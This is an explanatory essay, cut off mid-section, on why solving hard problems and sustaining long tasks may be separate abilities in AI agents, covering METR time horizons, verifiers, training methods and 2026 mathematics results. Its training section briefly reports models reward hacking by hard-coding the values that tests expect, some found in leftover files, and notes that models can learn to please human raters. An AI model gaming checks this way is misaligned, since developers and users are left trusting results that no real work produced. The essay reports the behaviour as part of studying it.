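# Difficulty and duration in AI agent performance: why solving hard problems and sustaining long tasks are separate abilities

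## The claim that difficulty and duration are separate

Intellectual difficulty and duration both affect whether an AI model can complete a task. Difficulty is how much insight, knowledge or reasoning the hardest parts of the work demand, and duration is how long the work takes. Proving a deep theorem is difficult even if the proof fits on a page. Moving a company's billing system to a new database takes weeks because it involves hundreds of changes, many of which depend on one another, but few of them would be hard for a competent programmer.

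As of December 2026, AI models have settled some of the most famous open questions in mathematics, yet they still fail at much software work that a competent engineer would finish in days. One explanation is that solving hard problems and sustaining long work are separate abilities, and that developers have made much more progress on the first. Sholto Douglas, who works on training methods at Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models), described the gap in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*. The other guest, his colleague Trenton Bricken, who studies the inner workings of models, disagreed with him about what was holding the models back.

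### Agents, verifiers and training

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. By itself, it answers a message and stops. An *agent* is a language model that acts in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, the output goes back to the model as new text, and the model chooses its next action. Each action is called a *step*. For an agent fixing a bug, the steps might be to list the files in a project, open one, change a line, run the program, read the error message and change the line again.

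The *scaffold* is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions and runs the loop. Bricken recalled that when he and Douglas last spoke with Patel, in 2024, Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent) didn't exist and everyone used models through a chat window. Douglas summed up that period as "copy paste, copy paste", with the user doing the scaffold's job by hand.

A model's *context window* is the amount of text, measured in tokens, that it can take into account at once. This limit hardly matters on a short task, because the instructions, the relevant files and the record of the agent's actions all fit. On a long task the record outgrows the window, so the scaffold has to drop some of it, summarize it, or have the model keep notes in files that it can reopen. In 2025, Bricken gave the example of a public experiment in which Claude played a Pokémon video game.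 Each new model got further, but he found the attempts painful to watch and blamed mostly how the model used its memory system.

A *verifier* is an automatic check of whether work is correct. For a school mathematics problem, it may just compare the answer with the known one. For a program, it is usually a set of tests, each of which runs a piece of the code and compares the output with what it should be. For a formal proof, it is a proof checker, a program that rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones.

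Developers use verifiers to train models as well as to grade them. Training begins with the model learning to predict each next token in an enormous amount of text. Bricken pointed out that this signal is rich because the model gets some correction at every token. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more probable. In the earlier version, people did the scoring by comparing pairs of answers and picking the one they preferred. Douglas argued that people are bad judges. They favor longer answers, for example, and a model can learn to please them without getting better at a hard subject. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards replaces the human preference with a verifier, which rewards an attempt if the answer is right or the tests pass.

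This method works well on some tasks, but two of its weaknesses matter for long ones. One is that the reward is sparse. Bricken compared it to learning chess when the only feedback is whether you won. A model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from, and Douglas thought language models avoid this problem largely because their earlier training already lets them solve some basic tasks. Developers can also pay people to break a task into parts that earn separate rewards, or spend the money on computing power instead and wait for the model to find a full solution. The balance may favor short tasks, because a model can attempt a competition problem a thousand times and get a clear result each time. A thousand attempts at a month-long project would cost far more, and most of them might fail for reasons that a single verdict at the end wouldn't identify.

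The other weakness of test suites, which are otherwise decent verifiers, is *reward hacking*, or passing the check without doing the intended work. Douglas described models that find out which values a test expects, sometimes by looking through leftover files, and write those values straight into the program.

Programs either compile or fail to compile, and answers to mathematics problems are right or wrong, which is a large part of why models improved so quickly in programming and mathematics. There is no comparable test for a good essay. Douglas guessed that AI would contribute to Nobel Prize-winning science before it produced a Pulitzer Prize-winning novel, because the science has more layers that someone can check.

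### Douglas's two axes and Bricken's doubt

Douglas told Patel that reinforcement learning on language models had finally worked. He said it could produce expert human performance given the right feedback loop, though he thought researchers had shown this conclusively only for competitive programming and mathematics. He then distinguished two axes, the intellectual complexity of a task and the time horizon over which it is done. Models had reached the peaks of the complexity axis "along many dimensions", he said, but nobody had yet demonstrated long-running work by agents, and only "the first stumbling steps" existed in 2025.

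He uses "time horizon" informally to mean duration. The research organization METR defines the term more narrowly, as the time humans take to complete tasks that an agent is predicted to complete at a stated success rate.

Douglas reported only that progress along one axis had run ahead of progress along the other. That is compatible with a single underlying ability that happened to show up in mathematics first. The more interesting claim is that the abilities are separate, meaning that a model could keep getting better at hard problems without getting much better at long ones. Douglas didn't say this, and his forecast suggests he didn't believe in any deep barrier. He expected that between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026, software agents would be able to do close to a day's work for a junior engineer, or a couple of hours of "quite competent, independent work". Bricken agreed, and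 added that performance was already uneven, since a model could save someone a whole day on routine website code.

The forecast uses a junior engineer's day and two hours of competent work as rough equivalents, so the length of the task depends on who we imagine doing it. Its deadline has now passed, though, so we can still compare it with the software results of 2026.

A year earlier, Douglas had said that agents were held back by a shortage of "nines of reliability". Engineers count reliability in nines, so success 90% of the time is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. When Patel reminded him of this, Douglas said that in retrospect it was probably the wrong diagnosis. He now saw the limits as missing context, trouble with complicated changes across many files, and the scope of some tasks. He said agents coped with hard problems when the problem was well scoped and the relevant material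 was in front of them, but struggled when the task was amorphous and they had to discover what was going on by trying things. He summarized this by saying that a model does well if you can give it a good feedback loop for what you want, and struggles if you can't.

Douglas's explanation fits the two-axis picture less well than it first appears to. Suppose an engineer gives an agent two jobs: making a particular failing test pass, and dealing with complaints that an app feels slow. The second job may well be quick, but the agent has to work out what "slow" means to these customers, where the delay comes from, and how much improvement is enough, and it has no test to show when it has finished. On Douglas's account, the agent should do worse on the slow app even if both jobs take an hour, and it should do fine on a very long job that provides a clear check every few minutes. Feedback therefore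 looks like a third variable, and duration may partly be a proxy for it, because long jobs in ordinary working life also tend to be vague.

Bricken wasn't persuaded that reliability was the wrong diagnosis. He thought models could already do far more sophisticated things than most users assumed, given the right scaffold or prompt. He cited a drug candidate from the research organization FutureHouse, where a model read a great deal of medical literature and proposed laboratory experiments that people carried out. His other examples were two people who had written whole books with language models and a very long prompt that made a model remarkably good at identifying where a photograph was taken. Later he added that real tasks offer so many possible actions at every turn that much depends on getting the model to stick to reasonable ones.

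Bricken's anecdotes are thin evidence, and he said himself that he had never compared the elaborate photograph prompt with a plain one. They show that a model can have an ability and use it inconsistently, but they don't quite show that inconsistency is what makes long tasks fail. If Bricken is right, though, there may be no special ability to sustain work. A long task would give a model more chances to make mistakes, and the solution would be to reduce mistakes per step. Difficulty and duration would still be different properties of tasks, but they wouldn't correspond to different abilities in models.

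### Where the difficulty axis stands in December 2026

Douglas was thinking of competition problems, which somebody has already solved, when he spoke of peaks in 2025. Models have since moved on to previously unsolved problems.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for roughly 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without bound in a finite time. The proof shows that this can happen to a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force. An unreleased OpenAI model, running as about 10,000 agents, found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model,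 GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The hypothesis dates from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread along the number line, and was widely regarded as the most important open question in pure mathematics. In August, Anthropic had reported that an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove it and failed, though the attempt raised the minimum share of the zeta function's zeros proven to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had worked out with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

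That certification shows what a strong verifier can do. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged an independently written checker accepting the entire proof in under 28 minutes. A proof checker doesn't check whether the statement being proved is the Riemann Hypothesis or a similar but easier problem, so the Lean community also compared Alpöge's statement with the one in Mathlib, a shared mathematics library that experts had already vetted, and found them identical. Software has no such reference copy, so a program can pass every test its developers wrote and still fail to do what the customer wanted.

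Both results are clear evidence that AI can solve hard problems. They are much weaker evidence that difficulty and duration are separate, because neither effort was short. The Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion output tokens over several days, and Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, citing the BBC, reports that the work on the Riemann hypothesis took six weeks. One could even read them as evidence against the separation, since in both cases sustained effort by AI succeeded.

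People directed a fair amount of the work, though. OpenAI staff noticed that a group of nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and decided that this made Navier–Stokes the most promising target. They moved agents to it from other problems and used another tool to pass the best ideas between groups. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Hindustan Times report *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* says that Alpöge found the chain of transformations central to the method, while Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me". Both goals were fixed from the start and can be stated in a few sentences. This is roughly the kind of task, enormous but not amorphous, on which Douglas would have predicted success.

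OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on October 6, gives cleaner evidence of difficulty without great length. It announced new results from an unreleased model and said the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* counts 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, with solutions to open problems or significant progress on them. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, so nobody had to redirect the work or merge the findings of thousands of agents. The model had about 4,000 problems to try, so if each group of results answers one problem, it solved or made significant progress on about 9% of them, which is a very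 high rate for questions that professional mathematicians had left open.

So a model can do very hard things in an afternoon. Whether doing long things is a separate ability depends partly on what "difficulty" and "duration" mean. The Riemann hypothesis stood open for 167 years, took Alpöge and Claude six weeks, and took a checker less than half an hour to confirm, and it isn't obvious which of those figures, if any, is the duration of the task. It also depends on why length would cause failure. Small errors might accumulate, an agent's earlier files and mistakes might interfere with its later work, or long tasks might just be the ones where nobody can quickly tell whether things are going well. Douglas made his forecast about engineering, so it also matters how agents now perform on software work that takes a person hours, days or weeks. Even a wide gap between theorems and software might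 not mean the abilities are separate, because both might rely on one general ability, with long tasks simply requiring more of it than today's models have.

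## What makes a task long and what makes it difficult

It can be hard to say how long a proof or a software project took, partly because "long" has several meanings. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) distinguish several kinds of length and point out that they usually increase together in ordinary work but don't have to.

### Five senses of "long"

*Human time* is how long a skilled person needs for the task. This is the most intuitive measure, but it depends on the person. In episode *47* of Daniel Filan's podcast (2026), METR researcher David Rein gave the example of writing 20 or 30 lines of code to process a small table of data. An experienced data scientist may need a few minutes, and a junior one 15 or 30. The time also depends on how well the person knows the project. METR times professionals who are new to a task, so according to its *Task-Completion Time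 Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who had worked on the same code for years might need much less.

*Running time* is how long the agent itself works. It differs from METR's time horizon, though people often confuse the two. Thomas Kwa, who worked on the time horizon research, explains in a note for METR (2026) that a five-hour horizon means an agent has a 50% chance of replacing about five hours of one person's work, not that it can work alone for five hours. On the tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

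Running time also has no single unit. Rein told Filan that on METR's longer tasks in 2025, an agent took about 10 to 50 steps, but it reasoned so much before each step that METR allowed it about 8 million tokens, roughly the length of six Bibles. The choice of unit matters even more when many agents work together. OpenAI's 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours, which is about a century of agent time if all of them worked throughout.

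An agent can also spend a long time on a short task, by repeating a failing command or reading irrelevant files. One remedy is to count only the steps that the best possible worker would take. But as Peng and colleagues note, this requires someone to know the best route already, for instance from an expert's demonstration.

They prefer to count *stages*. A stage is a part of the task with its own checkable condition for success, such as finding a bug or changing how a program stores its data. The *number of required stages* matters because an agent can fail at each one. *Dependency depth* is the number of stages in the longest chain where each stage needs the result of the one before. It ranges from one to the total number of stages.

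Renaming a hundred functions takes a hundred stages but has a depth of one, because the renames are independent and a hundred programmers could do them all at once. Suppose instead that a company stores each customer's full name in one field and wants to store first and last names separately. Somebody has to change the schema (the description of what the database holds), then the storage code that reads and writes the data, then the interface through which other programs request it, and then the client, the app that customers see. This migration has only four stages, but its depth is also four, because each change has to follow the one before. Most of the hundred programmers would have nothing to do on it.

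The number of stages in a task can differ from the number of steps an agent takes. A single shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) can change hundreds of files, so an agent might do all the renames in one step. An obscure bug might take it fifty steps and still be one stage. The number of stages also depends on who divides up the task, since "update the interface" could be one stage or ten. Peng and colleagues accept that neither count is an intrinsic property of the task.

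Finally, a task can be long in its *visible history*, the amount of earlier text the model can see when it chooses a step. This history can grow while the task stays the same. Chroma's *Context Rot* reports that 18 models from 2025 and earlier became less reliable as their input got longer, even on simple tasks. Visible history can also connect stages that are otherwise unrelated. An agent that does the renames one at a time has a record of the first 79 in its context window when it makes the eightieth, though nothing in the code links them.

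### Work that splits and work that a newcomer could take over

METR counts a task as long only if it doesn't split trivially into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour math problems would take one person about six months of full-time work, but METR treats them as a one-hour task done a thousand times. It treats a search for a few facts in ten million words the same way, because many people, or many copies of a model, could each search a portion.

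By the same rule, the roughly 4,000 math problems behind OpenAI's October announcement were separate tasks of one problem each, so their number is almost no evidence about whether models can do long tasks.

METR's example of a properly long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair brings up new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. The database migration meets METR's rule and the hundred renames don't, so the rule mostly selects for depth. It is less clear how the rule applies to some other tasks. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* calls any problem that needs many steps "deep", and gives the example of extending a video game from a couple of levels to many. A team could build most of those levels in parallel, so the game may have many steps but little dependency depth. Whether the split is trivial depends on how much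 the designers of level 30 need to know about level 29.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a related test. Suppose the person doing a job quits halfway through, and a bright stranger takes over after a short conversation and a look at their notes. If the stranger can carry on without much trouble, Byrnes expects that future language models will probably be able to do jobs of that kind, however long they are. He is much more doubtful about jobs where the stranger would struggle.

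The migration also passes Byrnes's test, since someone who arrives after the schema change can read the new schema and work on the storage code. A ten-year-old payroll system might fail it, because its programmers know hundreds of interrelated facts, such as that one strange-looking rule exists because of a particular customer's contract, or that a harmless-looking change to the tax module will break the holiday calculations. A project can be deep without requiring much of this knowledge, provided that each stage leaves behind everything the next one needs. But it isn't always obvious what the next stage will need, so writing a good handover can itself be hard.

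Byrnes thinks, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, that a model's real understanding comes almost entirely from its training, and that it copes badly with many unfamiliar, interconnected ideas in its context window. He imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts the model would fail at tricky questions that go beyond the books, because each sentence in them relates one concept it doesn't understand to another. A person could answer such questions after weeks of study, because studying changes their brain as well as their notes.

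Nobody has run this experiment. One reader objected that a model could write explanations for itself and build on them, and that further reinforcement learning might teach it to do this well. Byrnes also doubts that METR's eight-hour tasks require a model to learn anything. He thinks someone who had read billions of lines of code could do them by recombining what they already knew. If he is right, success on tasks of that length is weak evidence of how a model would perform on work that requires building up knowledge over months.

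### What "difficult" covers

Difficulty also has several components. Suppose a web shop sometimes charges customers twice. It might take *insight* to notice that every double charge happened in the hour that repeats when the clocks go back, or *specialized knowledge* of how payment networks resend a request that got no answer. The *size of the search* matters if the fault appears only when two particular settings out of the shop's 40 optional ones are both on, because testing all 780 pairs at a minute each would take 13 hours. The *goal* might also be *ambiguous*. If the manager has asked only for fewer complaints about billing, somebody has to decide whether to fix the fault, speed up refunds or reword the receipt.

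A difficult task becomes a long one when the person doing it has to search for the answer. A programmer who suspects the two settings that deal with dates may find the fault in five minutes, while a colleague with no idea where to look spends most of two working days on it. Insight makes the task short for the first programmer, and without it the colleague has a long but routine search.

The time a task takes a human can also hide how much specialized knowledge it requires. Filan pointed out to Rein that multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple kind of differential equation if you know how, yet far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out, since other benchmarks already measure difficulty by asking questions that fewer and fewer people can answer. Models do very well on those benchmarks, up to problems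 from the International Math Olympiad, but in 2025 they still struggled with errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. Rein hoped that timing people who already have the right expertise would better reflect the number of actions a task requires, though he called that idea "mushy".

METR's own FAQ, however, describes the time horizon as a measure of a task's difficulty. Length and difficulty are easy to conflate. One of METR's tasks is to find two inputs that produce the same fingerprint under an altered version of MD5, an old method for computing a short fingerprint of a file. Rein described this task to Filan as depending more on expertise than on long sequences of actions, but METR still assigns it a length in human time.

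Peng and colleagues argue that a task's difficulty depends on the agent and on its tools, information, feedback and resources. For example, reorganizing a program may be easy if a failing test points to each mistake, but hard if mistakes show up only when the parts are combined at the end. They would therefore measure difficulty by how often the agent succeeds at each stage, and ignore people's labels of "easy" and "hard". The drawback is that difficulty then can't explain why an agent fails at a stage, because it is defined by how often the agent fails there. The measure is still useful for studying long tasks, because an agent that can do each stage separately may still fail at the whole task. Their "horizon residual" compares the agent's performance on the separate stages with its performance on the whole task.

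By these definitions, a visual puzzle can be short but difficult. In a matrix puzzle, the solver has to work out the missing shape in a grid that follows a hidden rule. People often need less than a minute, but in early 2025 such puzzles still defeated models that could manage an hour of routine programming. Kwa's note for METR gives firmer evidence of this pattern. It reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks than for software tasks, partly because of poor perception. At that ratio, an agent with a one-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of 36 to 90 seconds on the visual tasks. The research group Epoch AI made a similar point in *Where's my ten minute AGI*, using simple computer tasks that took people a median of about 112 seconds. People completed about 73% of them, and the best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%.

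Insight, knowledge, search and ambiguity don't predict this well. The puzzle needs no special knowledge, the goal is clear, and most people consider only a few rules before they see the right one. Perhaps the models lacked insight, but they may just have misperceived the shapes. We wouldn't conclude much about someone's reasoning if they failed an eye chart because of poor eyesight. These cases support the view that difficulty depends on the worker, and they show that the time a task takes a human is a poor guide to difficulty across different kinds of work. They are weak evidence about whether sustaining long work is a separate ability.

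### Four kinds of software task

Length and difficulty are easier to vary independently within software. The table adapts a design by Peng and colleagues. Here, "long" means having many stages that build on one another, and "hard" means difficult for a competent programmer with no special background.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** | Write a 20-line script that adds up the sales in a spreadsheet | Notice that a password check gives away information through how long it takes to respond, and change the one line responsible |
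| **Long** | Move a billing system to a new database, following a written plan with a test after every stage | Break up an old payments system into separate services while it stays in use, with few tests and faults that appear only when everything is connected |

Long, easy tasks matter most for the claim that the two abilities are separate. If an agent could do every stage of the billing migration but not the whole migration, length would be to blame in some way. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) studies a laboratory version of such tasks by separating execution from planning, and finds that models fail at simple tasks once the tasks get long enough.

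Agents have nevertheless finished some jobs that would take people weeks or months. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a 2026 essay by a member of METR's staff, mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler (a program that translates C code into processor instructions), and others that ported a giant game. The results were imperfect, though better than most people had expected, and the tasks were very well specified. Writing a C compiler may be long but relatively easy for a model trained on textbooks that explain how to do it, even though most programmers would call it hard. C also has a published definition, and an agent can test its work by compiling a program and running it.

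We can't tell which column a task belongs in from human time alone. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, a 2025 model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks of similar length must therefore have differed greatly in some other way. Kwa mentions in his METR note that OpenAI found no correlation between models' success on freelance programming jobs and what each job paid, which should roughly track the hours involved. He says he still doesn't know why.

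### Why longer tasks also tend to be harder

In ordinary work, short tasks are usually easy and long ones are usually hard, so a model's failures on long tasks could be due to length, difficulty or both.

Long tasks tend to need more judgment. A one-minute programming task might be to write a single function with an obviously right answer. Over a day, a programmer makes design decisions that tests don't measure. Over a month, they also have to learn what colleagues and customers want and write code that other people can maintain. METR's tasks leave much of this out. They are all self-contained, as Kwa notes for METR, while most months-long work requires collaboration.

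They also tend to need narrower expertise, and METR's rule against splittable tasks may strengthen that tendency by excluding work that takes a long time only because there's so much of it. A larger share of what remains will be specialist work like the MD5 problem. Another of METR's long tasks, which Rein described to Filan, is to repair a neural network with scrambled embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model). Machine learning engineers need about eight hours to do this decently well. If agents fail at such tasks because they lack judgment or expertise, then the tasks' difficulty explains the failures, and we don't need to suppose a separate ability to sustain work.

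Three other explanations depend on length itself. The simplest is that more steps give an agent more chances to make a random mistake. The second is that a long run takes the agent outside the conditions of its training, because it has probably practiced mostly on shorter tasks and has to work from a long record of its own output. The third is that earlier errors in that record may make further errors more likely.

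The remaining explanation is poor management of time and resources. An agent can write a small function without a plan, but to get the best result from an eight-hour machine learning experiment, it has to divide up its computing budget, keep track of the hours, and drop approaches that aren't working. Models have often misjudged how long their own work takes and persisted with failing approaches. Managing time and resources is perhaps the most plausible candidate for a separate ability, because short tasks hardly require it, whereas making fewer random mistakes would help with short tasks as well as long ones.

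These causes occur together in natural tasks, so researchers need artificial tasks to separate them. Peng and colleagues propose giving an agent a set of independent edits and a set in which each edit builds on the last. Researchers would choose the edits so that the agent succeeds at individual edits about equally often in both sets. They could then keep the structure fixed and make the edits harder. None of the nine long-task studies that Peng and colleagues compared had carried out the full procedure.

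## How METR's time horizon is measured and what it combines

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how well agents handle long tasks. It uses natural tasks, where length and difficulty tend to rise together, and combines both into a single scale, the time a person would need.

### From tasks to a curve

METR needs tasks that a computer can score, because every agent attempts every task several times. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 such tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 are single actions that take a programmer one to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four file names is a shell script (a file of typed commands). Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take one minute to 30 hours. The last seven are machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, each of which METR counts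 as eight hours long.

The tasks between these extremes look more like ordinary jobs. Finding and fixing an error in the input files for a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Converting data from one format to another, with only a few examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. Rewriting parts of a trading-strategy testing program for a graphics chip, to make the program about 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

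METR then pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks, and records how long they take. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. For the 2025 paper, METR collected more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If one person finished in an hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary average would be two and a half. Using the geometric mean keeps one very slow worker from dominating the result. Where METR has no reliable time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate.

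Next, the agent attempts the same tasks. METR chooses a scaffold by trying the model on a small, separate set of tasks, then starts six independent runs of each task in the main set, with a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking and change the scores where necessary. Each run must count as a success or a failure, so if a task has a continuous score, such as how much faster a program became, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. For RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

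The last step is to fit a curve that relates the agent's success to human time. METR uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and works with the logarithm of human time, so that going from one hour to two counts as the same distance as going from ten to twenty. The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. METR estimates h and b separately for each agent. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is one and P is one half, whatever the value of b. The term (t/h)^b is the odds of failure, meaning the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding.

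Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of h = 16 hours and b = 0.86. Each doubling of the time a task takes a human multiplies the agent's odds of failure by 2^0.86, or about 1.8. On a one-hour task, the odds of failure are (1/16)^0.86, or about 0.09, so the predicted success rate is 1/1.09, or about 92%. To find the 80% horizon, we set the odds of failure to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and solve for t, which gives about 3.2 hours, a fifth of the 50% horizon.

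| Human time of the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 64% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 36% |

A ratio of five is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. But the ratio was nearly eleven for Claude Opus 4.5 when METR first measured it in December 2025. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. This ratio corresponds to b of about 0.58 and a much flatter curve. The 50% figure was a record, while the 80% figure was about the same as for older models. An agent can therefore get much better at long tasks without becoming more dependable on half-hour ones.

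### One scale for both axes

The formula includes the time a task takes a human but not the agent's running time, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean 16 hours of independent work. It also doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every 16-hour task. GPT-5 consistently succeeded at some tasks near its horizon and consistently failed at others. If it had a 50% chance of success on each of those tasks, six runs of the same task would all have had the same outcome only about 3% of the time.

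This pattern extends beyond GPT-5. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) looked at repeated runs by 26 models. If METR's curves were right and the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Whether an agent succeeds depends mostly on which task it gets, and much less on luck in a particular run.

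The time a task takes a human combines difficulty and duration. A task may take someone eight hours because it has forty routine stages, or because finding the one idea that solves it takes seven of those hours. METR counts both as eight-hour tasks. An agent's horizon would rise if it improved only at sustaining routine work, and so began to pass the first kind of task, or only at insight, and so began to pass the second. A rising horizon is good evidence that agents have improved at things that take people time, but it can't show which of the two abilities improved.

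Kwa and colleagues also read transcripts of failed runs, which give some idea of how the time horizon mixes the two abilities. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while the later model o1 did so in only two of 32. That looks like progress at sustaining work. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with eight for GPT-4, and the number caused by faulty reasoning hardly changed. The comparison is rough because o1 succeeded at more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. Overall, Kwa and colleagues attribute the longer horizons to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use, which would help with both solving hard problems and sustaining long tasks.

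### The record from 2025 to 2026

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that the horizons of the best models had grown rapidly. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and by the spring of 2025 OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days). They trusted this rate more than the horizon of any single model, because tasks that happened to be easy for AI would raise every model's horizon together and leave the rate about the same. They calculated that if the trend continued, agents would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

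METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was easy to cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table gives METR's estimates for some models on both suites, in minutes, with intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
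|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

The estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% although the model was the same. METR attributes such changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs. The old and new intervals overlap, so the estimates don't contradict each other, but the size of the change is a reason not to treat the horizon as a fixed property of a model.

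The new tasks also shortened the doubling time for recent models, from 165 days to 131 for those released since 2023 and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it had no rigid rule for selecting them, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from the choice of tasks.

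In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values, so the January figures in the table are slightly out of date. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that as of April, GPT-5 was at about three hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* had calculated that the 2019–2025 trend implied a best horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6's central estimate is already most of that figure, but METR's David Rein warned against relying on the central estimate: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

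The interval is wide because METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it well. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so it had few failures to show where its limit was. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive to time. To have four people attempt a 100-hour task, METR would have to pay for ten weeks of skilled work, and some of them might fail. Even in Time Horizon 1.1, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. METR has therefore measured human times least directly for the long tasks that matter most for the newest models.

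On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a task suite called TH2 and estimated that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold if it doubled every seven months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original one, along with more open-ended work. It also reports that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

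A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which lies between Time Horizon 1.1's estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Results on the longer tasks show no obvious slowdown, which is some evidence against progress stalling once tasks become long enough. It isn't strong evidence that agents can sustain any kind of work, because the result still depends on which long tasks METR chose and on how well anyone can estimate the time humans need for tasks that few people have completed.

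### Where human time stops tracking difficulty

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount, whether it goes from two minutes to four or from two hours to four. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 with METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve fitted to the data. They required only that the curve never go down and that it have the same shape for every model.

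They also needed a measure of difficulty that didn't come directly from human time, so they used item-response theory, the statistics behind many school exams. Examiners use it to infer how hard each question is from which students get it right, and how able each student is from which questions they get right, estimating the two together. In the preferred version of the re-analysis, the models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. They first estimate a task's difficulty from human time, then adjust the estimate using the models' successes and failures.

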